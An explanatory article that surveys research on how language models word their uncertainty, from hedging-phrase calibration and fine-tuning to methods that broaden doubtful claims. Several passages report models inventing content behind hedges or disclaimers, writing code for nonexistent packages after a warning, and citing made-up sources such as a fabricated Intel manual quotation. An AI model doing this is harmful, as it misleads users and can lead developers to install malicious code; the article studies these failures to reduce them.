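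The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The same phrase could correspond to one level of confidence in trivia and another in mathematics.

The averages for different phrases were also close together, so a model's choice of phrase revealed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but the averages for its phrases were among the closest together, so almost any phrase it used would have led to a similar prediction.

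Most models' phrases did keep a similar order from one dataset to the next, but largely because the ranking included "no hedge" as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, a user may learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but not much from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

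One possible reason is that models are bad at choosing words for probabilities, even when they are given the probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of 100 sampled probabilities each. The models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the correct summary numbers did not solve the problem. Most of the nine were small models, and the scoring penalized a model for never using some of the phrases, so the problem may be less severe for the best models.

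Asking for a percentage instead of a phrase doesn't obviously help. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign internally to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement among sampled answers, hedging phrases, and stated percentages. Models apparently have some information about which answers are doubtful that is lost when they state their confidence.

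### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tried to fix the wording without changing what the model believes. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 questions.
2. Estimate the confidence in each answer from the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
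3. Convert this number into a phrase, using the table below.
4. Insert the phrase into the answer. Either another language model rewrites the sentence, or a template adds a short sentence such as "It is likely."
5. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

| Confidence | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | Impossible |
| 0.10–0.20 | Almost impossible |
| 0.20–0.30 | Unlikely |
| 0.30–0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
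| 0.40–0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55–0.70 | Likely |
| 0.70–0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80–0.90 | Very likely |
| Above 0.90 | Certain |

The researchers based the table on a review of studies about how people interpret such phrases. An answer giving Penwick's birth year with a confidence of 0.6 would get "likely". The training examples are based on how well the model's own answers agree with each other, so nobody has to label which answers are correct.

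The version in which another model rewrote the sentences worked best. These are its cMFG scores on the same kind of obscure questions:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to hedge | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B did almost as well on two other sets of questions, with 0.76 and 0.77. Its improvement came at least partly from learning which answers to doubt, not just from hedging more. If it had attached the same mix of phrases to its answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, by a rough calculation from how often it used each one. However, GPT-5 graded the wording on the same scale that the researchers used in training. The scores therefore show that the model learned this scale, but not that ordinary readers would understand the phrases as intended.

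The fine-tuning left the asserted content almost unchanged, as the researchers intended. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and its mix of answers to a given question changed little. Where the model guessed a name before, it still did. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, for example, it answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us."

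This is a strange reply to someone who wants to know who the director was. The model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers to the obscure questions. In the training examples, "impossible" means that the model would probably give a different answer next time, but a reader would more naturally think that the model has evidence against the name. A person in this position would admit that they didn't know or give a broader answer, such as the film's decade. The method can't teach either response because it preserves the original guess.

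### When every sample repeats the same invention

All of these results depend on sampling, but a model can give the same invented answer every time. Agreement would then be high, and stating the invention without hedging would count as faithful. Sampling works well for a guessed birthday, which has no typical value, but it may work much worse for the objections in Penwick's fourth chapter, because a model could easily produce the same predictable objections each time.

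Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with their method can still be confidently wrong. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only giving the model more knowledge can remove them. Such errors are consistent with the aim of matching words to the model's internal state, but they mean a user can't treat an unhedged answer as a checked one.

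Agreement between sampled answers carries some information about whether they are right, although the objection is correct that it isn't proof. The 2026 paper reviews how well confidence measures separate right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. One sampling-based method averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

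A score of 0.79 is too low for a developer who wants a model to abstain from everything doubtful. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers. They argue that it should keep these answers and hedge them, and they propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors. That definition still includes an invention that the model repeats and states without hedging, even though the wording matches the model's confidence.

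A model could also learn to hedge without drawing on its confidence. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. This would often produce the right wording, since models are less reliable on rare subjects, but it would fail for an obscure fact the model had learned well or a detail about a famous person that it hadn't learned.

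The choice of measure also affects the results. If the software always picks the most probable word, all the samples are identical and the model appears certain of everything. Liu and colleagues adopted sampling partly because the other measures they tried agreed poorly with the models' wording. Their low scores are more convincing because this measure was relatively favorable to the models, but the improvements might not hold under another measure.

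Counting contradictions also favors vague claims. A model could write that Penwick's chapter "considers practical, financial and ethical objections", and ten sampled answers could each list different invented objections without contradicting that sentence. The model's measured confidence in the sentence would then be 1, and stating it without a hedge would earn a perfect faithfulness score, even though the model has no reliable information about the chapter.

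## How a hedge can hide that the content was invented

Suppose a user asks about chapter 4 of *The Lending Parish*, and a model replies, "The chapter likely argues that fines cost more to collect than they bring in." If the model's confidence in this claim is 0.7 and the user takes "likely" to mean about 70%, the wording matches the model's confidence, but the user can't tell where the claim came from.

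### What "likely" does not report

The sentence could come from the model's faint memory of a book review that mentioned collection costs. The model could also have inferred it from the title, or guessed it from the genre, since opponents of a fee often say it costs too much to collect.

The difference matters because the user may already have the same evidence as the model. Anyone can read the title, and most people can guess how an argument against fines would go. A user who treats the model's guess as a second opinion may therefore count the same evidence twice.

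Invented numbers show the effect. The user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the chapter discusses collection costs. If the model has some memory of the chapter, it might write this sentence 80% of the time when the chapter does discuss them and 20% of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the user's estimate should then rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If the model is only guessing from the genre, it writes the same sentence whatever the chapter contains, and the user's estimate should stay at 50%. If the model knows the genre better than the user does, its guess can tell the user something, but only about books of this kind.

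The source of a claim also affects what the user should do next. If the claim came from a review, the user could look for the review, but if the model inferred it from the title, the user needs the text.

A hedge such as "likely" expresses how confident the writer is, while a source statement gives the basis for a claim, as in "I haven't read the chapter, but from its title I infer that..." The two can vary independently. A historian with the chapter open might write, "I think he means collection costs," because the passage is obscure, while someone who has seen only the cover might feel sure of the contents.

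A model's statement about where it got a claim can also be false. Models keep no record of which page they learned a fact from, so "I recall this from a review" may be as much an invention as the claim it supports. Statements about the conversation itself are easier to check. For example, models have described images that nobody sent them, and a user can notice this because the user knows what was sent. The user can also judge whether a title supports the inference the model draws from it.

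### How the wording hides the invention

The examples below are all constructed. In each, the model's only information about Penwick's book is that it opposes late fines and responds to a concern about lost income.

A hedge can cover one detail while the rest of the sentence takes other details for granted:

> "Penwick's survey of forty parish libraries, which he presents in chapter 4, likely took place in 1955."

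In the sentence "Penwick's survey of forty parish libraries, which he presents in chapter 4, likely took place in 1955," the word "likely" applies only to the year. The sentence presupposes that Penwick did a survey, and it states without a hedge that the survey covered forty libraries and appears in chapter 4. Changing "likely took place" to "did not take place" shows which claims are outside the hedge, because they remain after the change. The new sentence still implies that there was a survey.

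If the model would give the survey a 5% chance of existing, and 1955 a 70% chance of being the right year if it does exist, the whole claim has at most a 3.5% chance of being true. A reader who takes "likely" to apply to the whole sentence would overestimate that chance about twentyfold. A better answer would be:

> "I don't know whether Penwick did a survey. I know only that he argues against late fines and responds to a concern about lost income."

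A hedge can also be accurate because the claim says almost nothing:

> "Chapter 4 likely examines the main objections to the proposal and responds to them."

This sentence would fit almost any book of this kind. The hedge makes the claim seem more substantial than it is, because people usually hedge only when they have said something that could be wrong.

Bjarnason (2023), in *The LLMentalist Effect*, compares chatbot answers to a psychic's cold reading, in which statements that would fit almost anyone seem specific to the listener. He used the comparison to argue that the intelligence of chatbots is an illusion, a position that later models have made very hard to defend. The comparison still fits a generic summary. The user supplies the particulars, for example by recalling an objection from the book and taking the sentence to refer to it. A better answer would be:

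> "I have no information about chapter 4 in particular. Most books like this answer objections somewhere, but I can't tell you which ones Penwick covers or where."

An opening disclaimer can hide an invention as well, if the model then writes as though it had the text:

> "I don't have access to the full chapter, but here is a summary. Penwick opens with the cost of rebinding. He then describes a dispute with the county council in 1956 and closes with letters from readers."

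The disclaimer is true, but it doesn't tell the user how the model could know about the dispute or the letters. A reasonable user might conclude that the model has read an abstract or a long review. "The full chapter" even suggests that it has seen part of the text. A better answer ties the guess to its basis and stops there:

> "I don't have the chapter. The only objection I know Penwick answers is about lost income. He may do that in chapter 4, but that is a guess. If you paste the text, I can summarize it."

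### A warning, followed by the code anyway

Disclaimers followed by invented content also occur in programming, where researchers have counted them. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests designed to tempt a model into inventing something. Many called for something impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible software package that nobody had published, such as "serde_ultra" for the programming language Rust. A smaller group contained other traps, including misspelled names of real packages.

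The researchers also wrote 91 control requests, changing as little as possible to make the task solvable, for example by naming a real package. They sent all 361 requests to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and collected one answer per request from each model. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers using a note that explained what was wrong with each request.

On the 270 trap requests, 54% of the answers contained ungrounded code, which counted as hallucination, and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were other sound answers, such as code that used the correctly spelled package. If a model warned that a package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway, the judge labeled the answer "hedged compliance" and counted it as a hallucination.

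| What the model did when it hallucinated | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Wrote the code with no warning | 66% |
| Gave a warning, then wrote the code | 19% |
| Solved a different task without saying so | 13% |
| Gave placeholders, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% |

The hedged share was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least and 4% for the two oldest models, which hallucinated most. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice that something is wrong with a request and later learn to refuse it. A model between these stages would often give a warning and then comply.

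The share of all trap requests that led to hedged fabrications supports this reading. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that share was 3–4% for the two oldest models, about 12% for the twelve models in the middle, and about 8% for the three best. It would rise and then fall in this way if models first began adding warnings to content they had been inventing silently, and later refused instead.

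The evidence for the trend is weak, however. The correlation between a model's hallucination rate and its hedged share was −0.46, with a p-value of 0.06. In a check of 42 hallucinations, the judge and a human agreed on the type of behavior only 67% of the time. The study also compared different models at one point in time, so it doesn't show any model going through the two stages. It included no closed commercial models.

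Counting every hedged answer as a hallucination is defensible even though the user was warned, because developers often copy the code without the warning, just as a program may store a guess in a database without its caveat. If the code names an invented package, the install command fails, unless an attacker has registered that name, in which case it installs malicious code. Dasu and colleagues suggest that coding tools could withhold code whenever the model has expressed doubt, or ask whether a task is feasible before asking for the code.

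The models had room to refuse more often. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, and 95% of their answers to the controls were correct.

Models also hallucinated more often when a trap request asked for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when it was phrased as a quick question or as coming from a learner (43–44%). Each request had only one phrasing, so these groups contained different tasks, but their order stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the type of task. A model may be less likely to question whether a package exists when the request treats it as an established part of the job.

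Some answers contained an invented source, which can be more misleading than a missing hedge. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, said that a nonexistent package for cleaning up web input came from Microsoft. A developer who believes this has less reason to look the package up. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about processors with a made-up quotation from an Intel manual.

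### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge can affect readers in several ways. The consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) describes a review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that separates three responses to a chatbot's errors. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is checking it against other sources, and reliance is using it in a decision. Research often treats the three as the same, but a reader can doubt an answer and still use it without checking.

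*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect people's reliance on AI answers. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. The first of these three groups saw answers without hedges. In the second, half of the answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in the third, half had an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems..."

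Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often, and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy improved because people relied less on wrong answers, though some still accepted them. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The improvement must have come from people being more cautious, which helps when half of the answers are wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily lead people to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

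A model should hedge where it is unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether readers benefit when it does. Their 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models are old, but the study was mainly about the readers.

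In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. The models were right on only 50–63% of the questions, which the researchers had selected to cover a wide range of model confidence. In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three different lengths that opened with wording for low, medium or high confidence. Readers trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

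When the opening words matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates came closer to that confidence, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opening hedge can therefore be useful, but each explanation in this study supported a single answer, so it was clear what the hedge applied to. A summary of an unseen chapter contains many claims, and if length also raises trust there, the invented details could restore the trust that the disclaimer took away.

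The position of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with help from a model that marked its uncertainty on single words, on the relations stated in the answer, or on the answer as a whole. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. Marking relations made people click on fewer links and search the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often.

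The result for single words fits the example of Penwick's survey, because doubt about the year may suggest that somebody has checked everything else. The experiment did not test that explanation, but it did show that more detailed uncertainty labels can reduce verification, so developers can't assume that such labels will make users more careful.

Style can also compensate for errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes research by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Since the systems differed in both style and accuracy, the equal ratings suggest that eloquence made up for the errors. The ratings don't show that users would miss the errors if both systems wrote equally well.

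McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a related study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. In the study, the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people ways to verify the information may help restore their skepticism.

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." might increase trust by making a chatbot sound more like a person. Kim and colleagues considered that such hedges might increase trust, but in their experiment the hedges reduced agreement. Kim's and Steyvers's teams both tested wording about confidence, so their results don't show whether a source statement such as "I am inferring this from the title" would help readers more.

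### When a hedged guess is useful

A model that never guessed would withhold many correct answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. They also report that most leading models rarely refuse, which keeps the correct answers but also many errors. Clearly labeled guesses would let users keep many of the correct answers without mistaking the errors for facts.

For example, a user might be trying to identify a novel they read as a child. The model could reply, "From the lighthouse and the two sisters, I'd guess it is one of these three books, but I don't recall the shipwreck you describe in any of them." Suppose the user can check the guesses in two minutes and would otherwise search for an hour. If p is the chance that one of the guesses is right, the average time saved in minutes is

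60p − 2

The guesses are worth checking if p is above about 3%. At 20%, they save ten minutes on average. The stated basis also helps, because the user may realize that the lighthouse came from a different book and tell the model to ignore it.

This works because the user can check a title quickly. A guess about what chapter 4 argues is less useful, because the surest way to check it is to read the chapter, after which the user no longer needs the guess. The guess could still help someone decide whether to order the book, as long as they know the model is guessing from the title.

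The benefit also disappears when no guess could be right. No code that depends on an unpublished package can work, so a warning followed by such code gives the developer nothing to try. The name of a real package that does the same job would be useful.

### Checks a reader can make

Readers can't judge a model's answer quite as they would judge a person's. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem. For example, exact details in a student's essay about a book suggest that the student has read it, but a model can produce such details without knowing the book.

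A user can check whether an answer depends on the book by asking the same question, in a new conversation, about another book on the same subject or one they have made up. If the answer stays nearly the same, little of it is specific to the original book.

A different answer is weaker evidence that the model knows the book, because the model may have invented an answer to fit the new title. ChatGPT did this when it wrote a detailed summary from the words in a fake web address. A stricter check keeps the title and changes a detail that the title doesn't reveal, such as the chapter number. If a book has eight chapters and the model readily summarizes chapter 12, that is a reason to distrust its summary of chapter 4.

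A reader can test whether a claim is generic by asking what kind of chapter would make it false. "Penwick says that fines cost more to collect than they raise" is false if he never discusses collection costs. It is hard to think of a chapter that would contradict "Penwick explores the wider implications of fines."

A reader can test an opening disclaimer by covering it and checking whether the rest still looks like a guess. If it doesn't, anyone who receives the text without the disclaimer will take it as fact, so a user who saves the text should at least mark each guess.

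The user can also ask, "Which parts of this do you know about the book, and which are you inferring?" The model may invent its reply, so the reply isn't conclusive. But if it names a review or a page number, the user can look it up.

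## Answering only as precisely as the model's knowledge allows

A hedge signals doubt about a claim but leaves the claim unchanged. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* points out that if a model answers that Albert Einstein was born "probably March 10, 1879", the reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. A model that is sure only of the year could instead answer "1879", which is correct, needs no hedge, and still gives specific information about Einstein.

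People routinely answer only as precisely as their knowledge allows, as the students in Goldsmith and colleagues' experiments did when they chose a ten-year range over a three-year one. Researchers have tried several ways of getting language models to do the same.

### One question, several correct answers

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva, who also devised the faithfulness score, began this line of work with *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so only the year was right in these answers. A test that accepts only the full date gives the model no credit for knowing the year, even if it answers just "1958".

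The researchers therefore built a test in which each of 12,452 questions comes with a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least detailed. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list, and its informativeness is

exp(−λ × (i − 1))

where i is the position of the matching answer and λ (lambda) sets how fast the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, for example, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. Wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0.

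They also proposed a simple way to produce such answers, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). DRAG samples several answers to a question and asks a language model what they have in common. If they share nothing meaningful, it returns "I don't know". For the three Bils dates, the result should be "1958". A majority vote would have to pick one of the wrong dates.

Google's PaLM 2-M got 50% of questions wrong when it answered normally. DRAG and a prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know" each reduced errors to 35–37%. With the prompt, the model declined 20% of the questions and gave correct but broader answers to 5%, whereas with DRAG it declined 7% and gave such answers to 20%.

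DRAG helped most with obscure subjects. PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the most detailed answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, but its accuracy leveled off when correct answers at any level of detail counted. This would be expected if training text contains more evidence for the decade of a person's birth than for the day. However, some of this accuracy may come from guesses that tell users little more than they could infer from a name. The researchers note that a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

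They did check a sample of 124 questions for trivial answers, meaning answers someone could give without seeing the name in the question, such as "Earth" for "Where was X born?" About 6% of the cases had trivial answers. The generic summary of Penwick's fourth chapter would also count as trivial under this check.

### Choosing the level on held-out questions

DRAG has no setting for how often its answers should be right. Jiang and colleagues added one in Conformal Linguistic Calibration. The method has five steps:

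1. Sample 100 answers to a question. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing and count the samples in each group. The largest group is the model's original answer.
3. Build a series of nested sets. The first contains only the largest group, and each later set adds the groups most similar to those already included, until the last set covers nearly all the samples.
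4. Have a language model (GPT-4o) write one claim for each set that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside.
5. Use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 samples a set must cover.

In the third step, similarity matters more than frequency. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. Otherwise the set would contain unrelated answers that no short claim could describe.

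The prompt for the fourth step presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. In the researchers' example, somebody thinks the best footballer of all time is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, and the summary is that the best player comes from South America. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored answers it recognized as false, so its summary did not reflect the smaller model's answers.

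One example is the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. With a small set, the answer is "Kiev / Kyiv". As the set grows, it becomes "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". Jiang and colleagues mark the first two as wrong. The last answer doesn't specify a region, so a birthplace in western Ukraine doesn't contradict it, but it gives someone who wanted the city only the country and a description that fits many cities.

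The fifth step provides the guarantee. Suppose a developer will tolerate errors in 30% of answers and wants to be 95% sure of staying within that limit. On 2,000 questions with known answers, claims that cover at least 60 of the 100 samples are wrong 25% of the time. If the true error rate were above 30%, a result this good would be very unlikely, so the 60-sample level passes. The system then broadens every answer until it covers at least 60 samples. If many developers followed this procedure, at least 95% of them would get a system whose long-run error rate was 30% or less.

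The 70% guarantee applies to average accuracy over many questions of the same kind, not to each answer. It may fail if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. Accuracy on new questions fell inside the guaranteed range on both SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. On SimpleQA, accuracy was also close to the bottom of that range, so the method wasn't making answers much vaguer than the target required.

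### When the broader claim is empty

A guarantee about errors doesn't ensure that answers are useful. Jiang and colleagues instructed their model judge to accept any answer consistent with the correct one, to avoid penalizing broad answers. Under these instructions, "Something" is acceptable when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" is acceptable when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A system could therefore meet any accuracy target by answering "something" to every question.

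The lenient judge also affects the paper's comparison with GPT-4o. The researchers report that their method made a small model more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2%. But GPT-4o got that score under the original grading, which is stricter about vague answers. GPT-4o also wrote the small model's broader claims.

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of these rewritings, so that it could broaden a claim directly to suit a requested level of confidence. These are some of its results:

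| Original claim | Rewritten to be "somewhat confident" | Rewritten to be "confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 | He was born in 1994 | He was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate" |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals | He played somewhere between 0 and 143 | He played a positive whole number of them |
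| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | His birthday could be any of a wide range of dates | No information about his birthdate is available |

The method works in the Kadegaon example, where the rewriter removes the district but keeps the state, which is still useful to know. The cricketer's "positive whole number" is uninformative because it is true of everyone who has played in such a match.

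The rewriter replaced a doubtful fact about Díaz with a new and rather odd claim, not a broader version of the original. Being born on May 8 doesn't make a birthdate unusual. A likely cause is that scattered dates have no natural description. Years can be grouped into decades and towns into countries, but days from different months and years have little in common.

The last claim about Whitnall is worse because it presents the model's ignorance as a fact about the world. The claim is false if any website gives his date of birth, while "I don't know when he was born" would still have been true.

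### Broadening a long answer claim by claim

A biography may contain fifty claims, and a model can be sure of some and doubtful about others. Sampling whole biographies and asking what they have in common is a clumsy way to sort them. Selective Abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, instead edits a single draft:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100, with a short reason.
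3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of broader claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" leads to "born in Poland", then "born in Europe", and then to dropping the claim.
4. It rates every step of the ladder, and the software picks the most specific one above the threshold.
5. The model writes the chosen claims up as fluent text.

Each step on a ladder should follow from the one before it, so that broadening can't introduce an error. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96.2% met this condition. Most of the others changed a different part of the claim instead of broadening it.

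To judge the edited answers, the researchers use two measures. Risk is the share of claims that are wrong, and coverage is the share of the original information that remains:

risk = 1 − (correct claims / all claims in the answer)

coverage = information in the edited answer / information in the original answer

The information in an answer is the sum of I(c) over its distinct claims, where I(c) is based on how many people or things fit the claim c. In the invented example below, Harold Penwick was born in Leeds and died in 1969. The example applies a threshold of 85 to four claims about him.

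| Original claim | Confidence | Information | True? | Claim after broadening | Information | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was a librarian | 97 | 0.45 | Yes | Unchanged | 0.45 | Yes |
| He wrote about libraries | 95 | 0.50 | Yes | Unchanged | 0.50 | Yes |
| He was born in London | 55 | 0.39 | No | He was born in England | 0.28 | Yes |
| He died in 1971 | 40 | 0.33 | No | He died in the 1970s | 0.19 | No |

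The original answer's risk is 50%. After broadening, one claim in four is wrong, so the risk is 25%. Coverage is 1.42 / 1.67, or 85%. Deleting the two doubtful claims would cut the risk to zero but also cut coverage to 57%.

Neither result is better on both measures, and a different threshold would change all the figures. Goren and colleagues therefore try every threshold and plot risk against coverage. The area under the curve is effectively the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. If two methods keep the same amount of information, the one with the lower curve at that point makes fewer errors.

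The study compared broadening with deletion on five models. The prompts were requests for 183 biographies from FActScore and a sample of 76 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100.

| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, broadening | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
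| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Broadening did better in every case, with average relative reductions in area of 20.68% for the biographies and 13.24% for LongFact. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, where the area fell from 11.6 to 7.5.

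Most of the benefit seems to come from letting the model broaden individual claims, rather than from the ladder itself. In another comparison, the model revised each doubtful claim freely, without writing an ordered series of steps. The full method beat this simpler one by only 7.13% and 8.28% on average, and did very slightly worse on gpt-oss-120b's biographies.

Selective Abstraction was much more effective than simply asking the model to answer at a level of detail that suited its uncertainty. At the same coverage, its risk was about 12 percentage points lower for biographies and 10 points lower for LongFact. Its advantage over DRAG was even larger, but DRAG was designed for questions with a single short answer.

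The scoring probably favors broadening, because an automated checker looked for each claim in Wikipedia and counted it as wrong if it found no support. A true detail that Wikipedia omits therefore counts as an error, and replacing it with a broader claim that Wikipedia supports looks like a correction. The study doesn't show how often this happened.

### Checking claims against evidence

Selective Abstraction relies on the model's own confidence. If search results or documents are available, a system can instead check whether they support the claim. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called compositional selective specificity. In the paper's illustration, the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but does not confirm the year in the draft, so the method keeps Geneva and drops the year.

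Each claim has one broader version, so the system can keep the original, use the broader version or omit the claim. A separate program scores how well the evidence supports both versions. The researchers grade the outcome with a utility score, which is the average of these points over all the claims in the draft:

| Outcome for a claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Original kept, and supported | 1 |
| Broader version used, and supported | 0.6 |
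| Omitted | 0 |
| Either version used, but unsupported | −1 |

With these points, keeping a claim that has probability p of being supported earns 2p − 1 on average, and using a broader version that has probability q earns 1.6q − 1. If p is 70% and q is 95%, keeping the original earns 0.40 and broadening it earns 0.52, so the system should broaden. If the broader version has less than a 62.5% chance of being supported, omitting the claim is better than broadening it.

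The main experiment used all 2,280 LongFact prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts, which contained 11,705 claims. In the table, "specificity kept" counts each claim as 1 if unchanged, 0.6 if broadened and 0 if omitted, whether or not the claim is supported.

| Method | Claims in the answers | Share supported | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft unchanged | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
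| Give the whole answer or none of it | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Broaden or delete doubtful claims | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Choose perfectly | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

The method raised the share of supported claims from 0.923 to 0.987 and kept 0.938 of the specificity. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 900 to about 150.

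Broadening contributed little to this. The published figures imply that the system kept about 10,820 claims unchanged, deleted 620 and broadened about 260. Deleting claims alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the improvement in utility. There were few claims to broaden because 92% of the claims in the drafts were already supported, whereas the open models in Goren and colleagues' study made far more errors.

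Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out prompts. They took the ones with the highest utility among those that, with 95% confidence, would leave no more than 10% of the claims unsupported. They don't present this as a full statistical guarantee, because they compared many thresholds on the same prompts. The 10% limit was also loose, since only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts were unsupported. Leaving the drafts unedited would probably have satisfied it.

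### Training a model to choose the level itself

All these methods edit or combine answers after the model has written them. Lukas Ellinger and Georg Groh, who wrote *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, instead tried to teach models to give the right level of detail on the first attempt.

The researchers asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. The training target was the most precise value, such as a year or a country, that at least 16 of the 20 answers agreed on. If there was no such value, the target was "I don't know". For other kinds of question, such as who wrote a book, they trained each model to give the most detailed answer it could reliably tell apart from wrong ones.

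Their score for dates gives a correct answer credit for the share of uncertainty it removes, starting from a span of 1,000 years. The right decade leaves 10 of those years and earns

log(1000 / 10) / log(1000 × 365) ≈ 0.36

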